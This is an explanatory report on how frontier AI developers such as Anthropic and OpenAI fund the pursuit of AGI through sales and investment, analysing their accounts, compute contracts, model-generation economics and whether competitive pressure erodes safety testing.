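# How selling AI pays for the pursuit of AGI, and what commercial incentives do to its pace and safety

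## The companies, their products and the cost of building AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Several companies say they are trying to build it. They pay for the attempt by selling the AI they already have and by raising money from investors who expect those sales to grow much larger. An AI model is the trained program inside a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT. Frontier developers are the companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

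OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have no older business to fund them. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, so both can draw on large advertising profits. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba with its Qwen models and Baidu with Ernie. In *AGI*, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build AGI. Business Insider reported in October 2024 that Meta had stated the same goal.

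The group of leading AI companies has grown. In *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, Weber and Renbarger (2025) recalled that a year earlier the contest had looked like Google against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, with Anthropic among the smaller players. By September 2025 they saw five serious competitors: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. These companies also do business with one another. For example, Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX's AI arm, the Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

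### What the companies mean by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which provides no test for whether a system qualifies.

Google DeepMind's researchers use a scale of five levels, from systems that match unskilled people to systems that beat every skilled person. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for the fourth level, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could meet this definition without meeting OpenAI's, or the reverse, because DeepMind leaves out physical tasks, which make up a great deal of paid work, but sets the bar for the remaining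 work at the top one per cent of skilled people.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI because of its science-fiction overtones and writes of "powerful AI" instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Unlike the other definitions, his also requires that the computers used to train the model be able to run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In early 2026, he thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away, though it could also take considerably longer.

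Others have tried to define AGI by its economic results. METR cites a test from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, of 10% growth in world output. The best-known economic test comes from Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) explains that for years the contract would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. With so much money at stake, the two companies needed a more precise definition than the charter's. According to documents leaked to The Information, a technology news site, in 2024, they agreed that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI did not expect even a first annual profit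 until 2029.

The figure was a sensible protection for Microsoft, since OpenAI could otherwise have ended Microsoft's rights by announcing a breakthrough. But it is an odd definition of intelligence, because a system that did most human work but cost too much to run would fail the test, while a narrower product with enough paying users might pass. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 regardless of its technological progress. Willison reads this as the end of the clause, which is consistent with the announcement's wording.

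### How the companies sell AI

Businesses mostly pay by use. They are charged by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads or writes, so a customer who sends long documents or sets a model to work for hours pays more. Many connect their software to the model through an API (application programming interface) and build it into their own products. Amodei told Big Technology (2025) that Anthropic earned most of its revenue this way. In its 2026 prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, Anthropic called the arrangement "pay-for-intelligence" and expected sales by use to remain the substantial majority of its revenue, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

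Individuals more often pay a fixed monthly subscription. The company then earns the same from a light user as from a heavy one, though the heavy user costs it far more in computing. Free users also cost it money, but it can earn something from them by charging advertisers for their attention. Google and Meta grew rich from advertising before they offered chatbots.

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, also resell models. A business can buy Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, and the cloud company sends the bill, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). All three resellers also build or sell competing models, and they can see Anthropic's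 prices. OpenAI has been free to sell all its products through any cloud provider only since its April 2026 contract.

A large parent company may not sell its model separately. Google puts its Gemini models into its search engine and office software, and Meta puts an assistant into its messaging apps. The company then benefits through more searches, more advertising or fewer lost customers, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of that benefit comes from the AI.

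### Why frontier research is so expensive

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers improve. The developer then trains it further on practical tasks such as fixing software. Inference means running the trained model, for example to answer a paying customer. The developer pays for training before the first sale, while inference costs rise with every sale. Researchers also need chips for experiments, many of which never lead to a product.

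"Compute" usually means the chips, data centres and power used to build and run AI, or the computing work they do. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists Anthropic's compute costs as cloud provider fees, data-centre space, equipment leases and energy bills.

Developers keep buying more compute because their models have kept improving as a result. Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document the "scaling laws", which describe how models get predictably better as developers add compute and training tasks. Amodei has a financial interest in this view because he sells the resulting models, and METR notes that some researchers think AGI will need fundamentally new methods. But the companies have based their spending on the scaling laws. If a known amount of extra compute produces a better model, a developer that cannot afford it can expect to fall behind competitors that can.

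Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Its first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, would have covered about six days of that spending. Some of the compute served paying customers, so research cost less than the total. But even a tenth of the total, $733 million, is more than any university department could afford, and a charity that raised that much once would need to raise more the next year.

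### How to read the accounts

Young AI companies grow so fast that ordinary financial terms can mislead. In an invented example, a developer's monthly sales climb steadily from $10 million in January to $40 million in December. Over the year it spends $350 million on salaries, rented compute and other running costs. In January it also buys $300 million of chips, which it expects to last three years. Its investors hold convertible notes, loans they can swap for shares, and the notes gain $1 billion in value because the company's valuation has risen.

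| Measure | Amount | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $300 million | Twelve months of sales |
| Run rate in December | $480 million | December's $40 million times twelve |
| Capital expenditure | $300 million | The purchase of the chips |
| Operating loss | $150 million | $350 million of running costs, plus $100 million for one year's share of the chips, minus revenue |
| Net loss | $1,150 million | The operating loss plus the $1 billion rise in the notes |

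Run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. It includes revenue the company has not yet earned, so it can be much higher than actual revenue for the year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* (2025), citing unnamed sources, put Anthropic's run rate at nearly $1 billion in December 2024. Anthropic later filed revenue of $386 million for the whole of 2024.

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million. Operating loss is the amount by which operating costs exceed revenue. It is the better guide to whether the business can cover its costs, because net loss also includes financing and changes in valuation. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) attributes most of the difference to a non-cash loss of $72.4 billion, which accounting rules required Anthropic to record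 because its convertible instruments had become more valuable to the investors who held them.

Capital expenditure buys lasting assets such as buildings and chips, and accountants spread its cost over several years. Google and Meta build many of their own data centres, so a burst of spending lowers their profits gradually. Anthropic rents much of its capacity, and the rent counts as a cost when it falls due.

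The source of a figure also matters. Anthropic has filed its accounts with the US market regulator and faces legal liability if they mislead investors. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks to reporters, often without the definitions needed to compare it with other companies' figures. Google and Meta also file accounts, but AI is only one part of the businesses they cover. Forecasts from any source deserve the least weight.

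### From laboratory to business

AI research was already moving into companies because they had the money when, in 2014, Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose stated aim was to build AGI. Amodei left academia that year because companies could fund the work he wanted to do. He considered Google but joined the Chinese search company Baidu, which, Big Technology reports, had given the researcher Andrew Ng a budget of $100 million.

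OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, partly as a counterweight to Google. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected to need "substantial resources". In 2019 it turned to outside capital through a company that capped investors' returns, with Microsoft as its main partner. OpenAI conceded at the time, in a statement that Willison quotes, that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its early technology, and within a year it was selling access to its models.

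Several OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic in 2021 to make AI systems that people could better understand and control. The company raised $124 million that May in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It had no chatbot on sale in April 2022. That month it raised another $580 million, when it had around 40 staff, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026).

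OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was immediately popular. Google, which had a chatbot it had not released to the public, announced a public rival, Bard, in February 2023. In April it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had made $33 billion in revenue in nine months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

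### Two claims about sales and safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they want AGI to benefit humanity, and their defenders argue that sales are the only way to fund a safe version of it. OpenAI made part of this argument in its charter, which says that the company must be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turns out, because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. Staying there costs billions of dollars a year, and the people willing to pay are customers, or investors who expect customers. On this view, a cautious company that refused to sell would soon drop out, and less cautious ones would build AGI without it. The argument is weakest in its claim that sales are the only way, since governments pay for some very expensive science, and Google and Meta could fund a laboratory from advertising.

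The opposing claim is that sales make safe AGI less likely. Revenue goes to the company with the better current model and pays for its next one, so each developer has a reason to shorten anything that delays a release, including safety testing. The developers share some of this worry. In the same charter, OpenAI wrote that it was concerned about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions", and Shah and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom on safety. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) doubts that good intentions are a sufficient safeguard, and points out that Anthropic tells investors it cannot assure them that it will achieve its purpose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unilaterally. He also reads it as showing that Anthropic's business plan depends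 on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the research behind more capable AI systems, and that the company fears losing to rivals without it.

Selling AI may be the only way to raise enough money to build AGI, and it may also push every developer to move faster than its safety work allows. If both are true, it matters how strong that pressure is, and whether laws, agreements or the companies' own structures can weaken it without cutting off the funding.

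## How sales pay for research and for the next model

Anthropic spends most of each dollar a customer pays on things other than answering that customer. In the first half of 2026, the computing needed to serve paying customers took about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Marketing and fees to partners that resell Claude took almost 20 cents more, leaving about two-thirds of the dollar. Compute for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 36 cents, and staff, administration and other operating costs took about 34. In total, Anthropic spent roughly $1.04 for every dollar it earned.

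Most of these figures follow from Anthropic's filed accounts. But Anthropic did not break down its whole compute bill, and the research share is an estimate from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

| Measure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
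| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed, as "cost of revenue" |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Press estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Press estimate |
| Revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% | Calculated from filed figures |
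| Revenue left after serving costs, partner fees and marketing | 2% | 66% | Calculated from filed figures |
| Operating loss | $2.14 billion | $0.69 billion | Filed |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. This is partly because Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it has in any quarter does not follow that quarter's demand. When demand surged, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this shortage also held down serving costs.

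The journalist Casey Newton gave another reason in an NPR interview, Inskeep and Newton's *Anthropic is preparing to go public* (2026). He said Anthropic could charge so much more than its serving costs because its model had arguably been the best for most of the past year or two, but that its rivals' models keep improving. If he is right, the 85% margin depends partly on Anthropic's lead and would shrink if Anthropic fell behind.

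The margin was higher than people expected. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (November 2025), a Turkish report, put Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, at minus 94% in 2024 and relayed a forecast of 77% for 2028. Anthropic beat that forecast two years early if partner fees do not count as a direct cost, but had not yet reached it if they do.

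The margin also depends on how Anthropic splits its compute costs between serving customers and research. It runs its chips as one pool and does not disclose how it decides the split. If it had counted another $1 billion of the half-year's compute as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been 79% and the operating loss would have been the same.

Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use, even though chips were scarce and each dollar of compute that served customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. An extra dollar of compute might have brought in less, but a company trying only to maximise its 2026 profit would still have moved chips from research to customers until it ran out of buyers. Anthropic presumably kept so much back because it did not expect its current models to sell for long.

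Anthropic keeps less of each dollar from sales through cloud companies than from direct sales. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full amount the cloud company bills as revenue, then records the cloud company's share as a selling cost. Partner fees rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, the Hindustan Times reported, and cloud marketplaces sold about $7.8 billion of Claude. If the cloud companies received all those fees, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar they sold. Their share is lower if other partners received some of the money. If the cloud companies kept 35 cents, Anthropic had about 50 cents left from each dollar of cloud sales after their share and the cost of running Claude, compared with about 85 cents from a direct sale.

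Customers were already covering Anthropic's cash costs despite the operating loss. Some operating costs, such as pay in shares, use no cash, and Zvi puts the half-year's cash flow at positive $3.9 billion. By the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it raised another $81 billion by selling shares, which The Week's *Anthropic* called the largest such offering in history. Investors paid for the early losses, but in 2026 sales paid for most of the research, while the investors' money backed contracts for future compute.

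### The third quarter

Anthropic added its July to September results in an amended filing on 2 November. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic* summarise them. The first quarter's operating result comes from subtraction, and the compute figures for the first two quarters come from the half-year total and the second quarter's revenue per dollar of compute.

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
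|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | About $3.4 billion | About $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | About 72% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | Loss of $1.67 billion | Profit of $0.97 billion | Loss of $0.57 billion |

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and its compute costs rose by about $4.3 billion. The company had run short of capacity and bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this a main cause of its operating loss.

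Compute was only part of the cause. Sacra also lists about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations, without which the quarter would have shown an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic's unadjusted operating margin fell by about 12 percentage points, from 8% to -3%. The adjusted margin it publishes, which leaves out charitable gifts and pay in shares, fell only from 19% to 15%, so only about a third of the decline came from the everyday business of selling and developing models. Pay in shares is still a cost to existing owners, because it dilutes their stakes, but it doesn't mean that customers became less profitable to serve.

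It is unclear how much of the extra compute went to customers and how much to research. Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to compute includes both uses, so it should not be read as a gross margin.

### OpenAI, the advertising companies and the Chinese developers

In 2025 OpenAI had nearly three times Anthropic's revenue and spent a similar amount per dollar of revenue. OpenAI's audited figures for the year leaked to the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic spent about $2.76 that year, on filed revenue of $4.59 billion, and had cut the figure to $1.04 by the first half of 2026. No comparable accounts exist for OpenAI in 2026.

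According to the leaked figures, OpenAI spent more on research than it earned in revenue in both 2024 and 2025, so it would have lost money even if serving customers had cost nothing. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, received close to half of the $34 billion and about 81% of what OpenAI spent on serving customers.

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion for research and development and $2 billion for inference. Only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went on experiments, models that never reached customers and other groundwork. The research share, about 70%, is close to Anthropic's in 2026, although the two companies' categories may not match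 exactly.

Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and believes that Anthropic had significantly less compute at the end of 2025. Having fewer chips and fast-growing sales to businesses would help explain how Anthropic reached an operating profit first. Serving free users also adds to OpenAI's costs. According to Sacra, OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, including those who pay.

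Alphabet, Google's parent company, had operating income of about $112 billion in 2024, and Meta had about $69 billion, so neither needs its models to cover their own costs. Alphabet could have absorbed OpenAI's entire 2025 operating loss and kept more than four-fifths of its 2024 operating income. Neither company's accounts show whether its models earn back what they cost, because Alphabet reports the development of its general AI models together with other central costs, and Meta spreads its AI spending across business segments that also include Instagram and virtual-reality headsets.

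The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had to disclose their finances in prospectuses to list their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu reported 2024 revenue of about 312 million yuan and research spending of about 2.2 billion yuan, while MiniMax reported about $31 million and $189 million. Both companies therefore spent six or seven times their revenue on research. These sums are far smaller than OpenAI's, but the companies' position resembled that of Anthropic, which lost $2.98 billion on revenue of $386 million in 2024. A developer at that stage depends almost completely on investors, and its sales mainly help persuade them that larger sales will follow.

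### The arithmetic of model generations

These losses could come from selling models for less than they cost. They could also arise if every model is profitable but the company keeps spending more on the next one. Amodei favours the second explanation.

A model generation is one model or family of models, together with the research that produced it and the sales it earns before a successor replaces it. Suppose a generation costs C to develop in one year and earns r × C the next, after the costs of serving customers. Its lifetime profit is C × (r − 1), so it pays for itself whenever r is greater than 1.

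In that following year, however, the company is also developing the next generation. If development costs grow by a factor g from one generation to the next, it spends g times C. The company's result for the year is what the old generation earns minus what the new one costs:

result = rC − gC = C × (r − g)

So the model makes money if r is greater than 1, but the company makes money only if r is greater than g. When r is between 1 and g, every model is profitable but the company loses money, and the loss grows by a factor of g each year because C does.

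Amodei gave an example in a 2025 podcast interview. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the company also spends $1 billion on the next model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10 billion on the model after that. Here r is 2 and g is 10, if his sales figures are net of serving costs. In the last row of the table, spending then stops growing.

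| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nothing | $0.1 billion | Loss of $0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | Loss of $0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | Loss of $8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | Profit of $10 billion |

Each model brought in twice what it cost, but an outsider who saw only the last column in 2025 would conclude that the business was getting worse. Once spending levels off, a single good year more than repays the $8.9 billion that investors had put in.

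This outcome depends largely on the last and largest model. In the example, the $10 billion generation costs nine times as much as the previous two combined, which made a total profit of $1.1 billion. If the third earned back only half its cost, it would lose $5 billion, more than four times that profit. A record of profitable models is therefore weaker evidence of future profit than it looks, because the next model always costs far more than the earlier ones.

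The argument also depends on what C includes. Most successful models will look profitable if C covers only the final training run, but r falls if C also includes failed experiments, abandoned models and researchers' pay. The difference is probably large, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. A company has to cover all these costs, so the wider definition is better for judging whether sales can sustain research.

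Finally, r depends on how long a model sells. A model that earns a steady margin and returns twice its cost over twelve months would only break even if a successor or a rival displaced it after six. A company can become profitable by earning more each month, keeping each model on sale for longer or slowing the growth of its spending.

### What the accounts say about r and g

Anthropic's half-year accounts allow a rough calculation, if all its spending apart from serving and selling counts as the cost of the next generation. This cost rose from about $2.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $11.4 billion in the first half of 2026, so g was about 5.3. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had about $10.7 billion left after serving and selling costs, or roughly 5.0 times what it had spent on the next generation a year earlier. The formula then gives $2.2 billion × (5.0 − 5.3), a loss of about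 $0.7 billion, which matches the filed operating loss.

The match proves nothing by itself, because the calculation only rearranges the accounts. But it does show that Anthropic came close to breaking even because sales kept up with development costs, which rose more than fivefold in a year, and not because it restrained its research. Amodei's illustration used a return of 2 on each generation and cost growth of 10, whereas both were near 5 in Anthropic's figures.

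Anthropic's annual losses widened as his illustration predicts, from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express. They then shrank to $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter compute costs again grew faster than revenue, rising about 78% from the quarter before while revenue rose 47%.

The figure of 5.0 exaggerates what the earlier research returned, because some of the models Anthropic sold in 2026 also came from research it did that year. A harsher test is whether sales in the first nine months of 2026 repaid everything Anthropic spent in 2025, which was $12.65 billion in operating costs, including the cost of serving that year's customers. Assume that customers used all of the third quarter's compute, and that partner fees and marketing took the same share of revenue as before. Anthropic would still have had about $14.5 billion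 left after the costs of serving and selling. That would cover the 2025 costs, but not the 2026 research as well. So Anthropic's sales probably repay its research within about a year, although the accounts don't show how much of that return came from any one model.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) reached a less favourable result for OpenAI. It covers GPT-5 and the other products OpenAI sold between GPT-5's launch in August 2025 and the arrival of its successor about four months later. It estimates that about half of revenue remained after the compute costs of running the models. After staff pay, marketing and other running costs, OpenAI had probably made a loss before counting any research. Even the half left after compute costs was too small to cover the research that had led to GPT-5, so r was below 1 for that generation.

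Timing explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's researchers looked at four months in 2025, when Anthropic was also losing heavily, and they relied on reported and estimated figures. They also noted that research for GPT-5 could help produce later models, in which case it would be wrong to charge its full cost to GPT-5. But GPT-5 is still a counterexample to the claim that every frontier model pays for itself. DonanımHaber reported in late 2025 that OpenAI expected to use up $14 billion of cash in 2026 and $115 billion in total by 2029, so the company seems to have planned for more years of losses.

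### Why models earn for such a short time

Models released within the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to Murthy Grandhi, an analyst at the data company GlobalData. If that share is right, they earned at least $13.6 billion of the roughly $17 billion in the filing, and none of them had been released at the start of the year.

Anthropic is one cause of this turnover. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less than Opus 5 for a typical task because its price is lower and it is more efficient. Customers have little reason to keep using a model that costs more and does less. Anthropic said it had preserved its margins, but the same percentage margin on a smaller bill yields less profit. Customers would have to run about two-thirds more tasks at the lower cost for Anthropic's revenue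 to stay the same.

Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra, but usage grew enough that total revenue still rose 47%. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said the company's revenue could keep growing despite falling prices as long as use of Claude grew faster than the price per token fell. So far it has, but that growth requires more compute, and Anthropic's supply was limited.

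Rivals force some of these price cuts. Sacra reports that many companies buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. OpenAI has also cut its prices to developers aggressively. In one week of August 2026, its GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, while Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter cautions that tokens are not the same as spending, and a cheap model attracts bulk work. Rolfes's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for the data company PitchBook, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, at six to twelve months. With a six-month half-life, only a quarter of the lead would remain after a year.

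Open-weight models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Their developers publish the internal numbers that make the models work, so any company with suitable chips can run them and sell access. These companies do not have to recover the cost of development, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of running the models. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by about three months on average. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its large Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and American hosting companies were soon selling access to it. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 on an earlier Kimi model and used it for work that it might otherwise have paid Anthropic to do.

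Selling a model can help competitors catch up through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The seller earns revenue from those answers but unintentionally helps a rival. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic has tried to limit the practice but gave no further detail in its amended filing on how much it contributed to revenue.

Anthropic's customers have stayed much longer than its models have. By September 2026, those who had been buying a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much, even counting those who had cut back or left. More than half of the customers worth at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025. Changing supplier takes effort once staff have built their routines around Claude, and Rolfes expects this obstacle to last longer than any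 lead on benchmarks. This helps Anthropic sell its next model to existing customers, but it adds little to the old model's earnings because those customers move to the new one.

### Dependence on the next release

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic told investors it must keep releasing more capable models to attract customers and grow revenue. The third-quarter figures are consistent with that, but the 80% share can mislead because it measures which models customers chose when new ones were available, not how much they would have spent if Anthropic had released nothing. Many would have kept paying for the older models, at least until a rival offered something clearly better.

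Disappointing releases may slow a company's growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter but more slowly in the third. Zvi attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. He says people disliked three successive versions of Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He thought Opus 5.5 had put Anthropic back in front and expected a strong fourth quarter.

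But other explanations fit the same numbers. Zvi also passes on claims that usage dips in the summer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was nearing saturation, in which case a better model would help less. A shortage of compute may also have limited sales. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, about 18% above the average pace of the third quarter. This could reflect a recovery after Opus 5.5, but it could also be ordinary growth, and the figure is an outside estimate.

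Even so, Anthropic has good reason to fear a late release. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many of its customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Five customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue. Anthropic also has to pay for most of the compute it has ordered, whether or not customers use it.

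The cost of delaying a new model depends mainly on what rivals release in the meantime. If they release nothing better, customers keep paying for the current model, and each extra month on sale raises the return on the research behind it. If a rival releases something better, Anthropic can lose a few weeks of sales and also its customers' next round of spending.

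## Investors, long contracts and the cost of slowing down

Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months ahead because a supplier first has to find a site, connect it to the power grid and get chips. Anthropic warned investors that permits, lawsuits and shortages could delay this work, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). Few suppliers would build on this scale without a guaranteed buyer, so they want contracts that last for years. Anthropic's contracts run from one to 20 years.

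Nobody knows how much compute customers will want by then. Seoyoung Kim, a finance professor at Santa Clara University quoted in finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026), said that many customers don't know how much compute they will need next year, many suppliers don't know how many chips to order, and chipmakers don't know how many to produce.

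A long contract puts much of this risk on the developer. Suppose a developer expects to need $10 billion of compute a year and signs a five-year contract for that amount. It then owes $50 billion, even if its forecast is wrong. If customers want only half that much compute, it has to find another use for the remaining $25 billion worth. If they want twice what it contracted for, it has to turn some of them away or rent more at short notice.

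Anthropic and OpenAI have both ordered too little computing capacity and had to buy more at short notice and at high prices. Anthropic did so in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI did so in 2025, and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026). After shortages like these, a very large order can look like the safer choice.

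### What Anthropic and OpenAI plan to spend

Anthropic has committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, The Tech Portal reports. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and payments continue until 2045. The amount due within 12 months is about 77% more than Anthropic would spend on compute in a year at its third-quarter rate, and slightly more than the $67.8 billion in revenue it would take in over a year at that quarter's rate.

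Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) and CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) describe the largest contracts.

| Supplier | Commitment | Length | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year equipment leases | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | About $121 billion | To July 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
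| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Mostly on 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | To May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

In an earlier prospectus, which Reuters saw in September, Anthropic put its planned spending at $518 billion or more. It told investors that about 80% of this was spending it could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts came to $413.7 billion at the time, which is about 80% of $518 billion. The rest of the planned spending was for SpaceX capacity and AMD chips.

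The 80% share does not apply to the $895.4 billion, which has a different basis and excludes AMD. But the same four contracts make up about 47% of the larger total, so at least that much is firm. Purchases account for about $314 billion of that total and leases presumably for the other $581 billion, and a tenant usually cannot cancel a lease. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) similarly warns that MarketWatch's $807 billion estimate mixed fixed obligations with spending that might never happen.

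OpenAI plans to spend almost as much in five years. In a July presentation to investors, it forecast $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure, $262 billion of other costs and $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. Investors and lenders would have to cover the $278 billion shortfall. OpenAI may have more room to cut back than the totals suggest, because its figures, which leaked to the Financial Times, are plans, whereas Anthropic's are obligations in a legal filing.

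OpenAI has several times raised its forecasts of cash burn, the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it takes in. In the table, the five-year totals for the first three forecasts are sums of annual figures, and OpenAI may not have defined cash burn the same way in every forecast.

| When OpenAI made the forecast | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
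| Early 2025 | $8 billion | $20 billion | Surplus of $14 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $17 billion | $35 billion | Burn of $69 billion |
| Early 2026 | $25 billion | $57 billion | Burn of $179 billion |
| May 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Burn of $305 billion |
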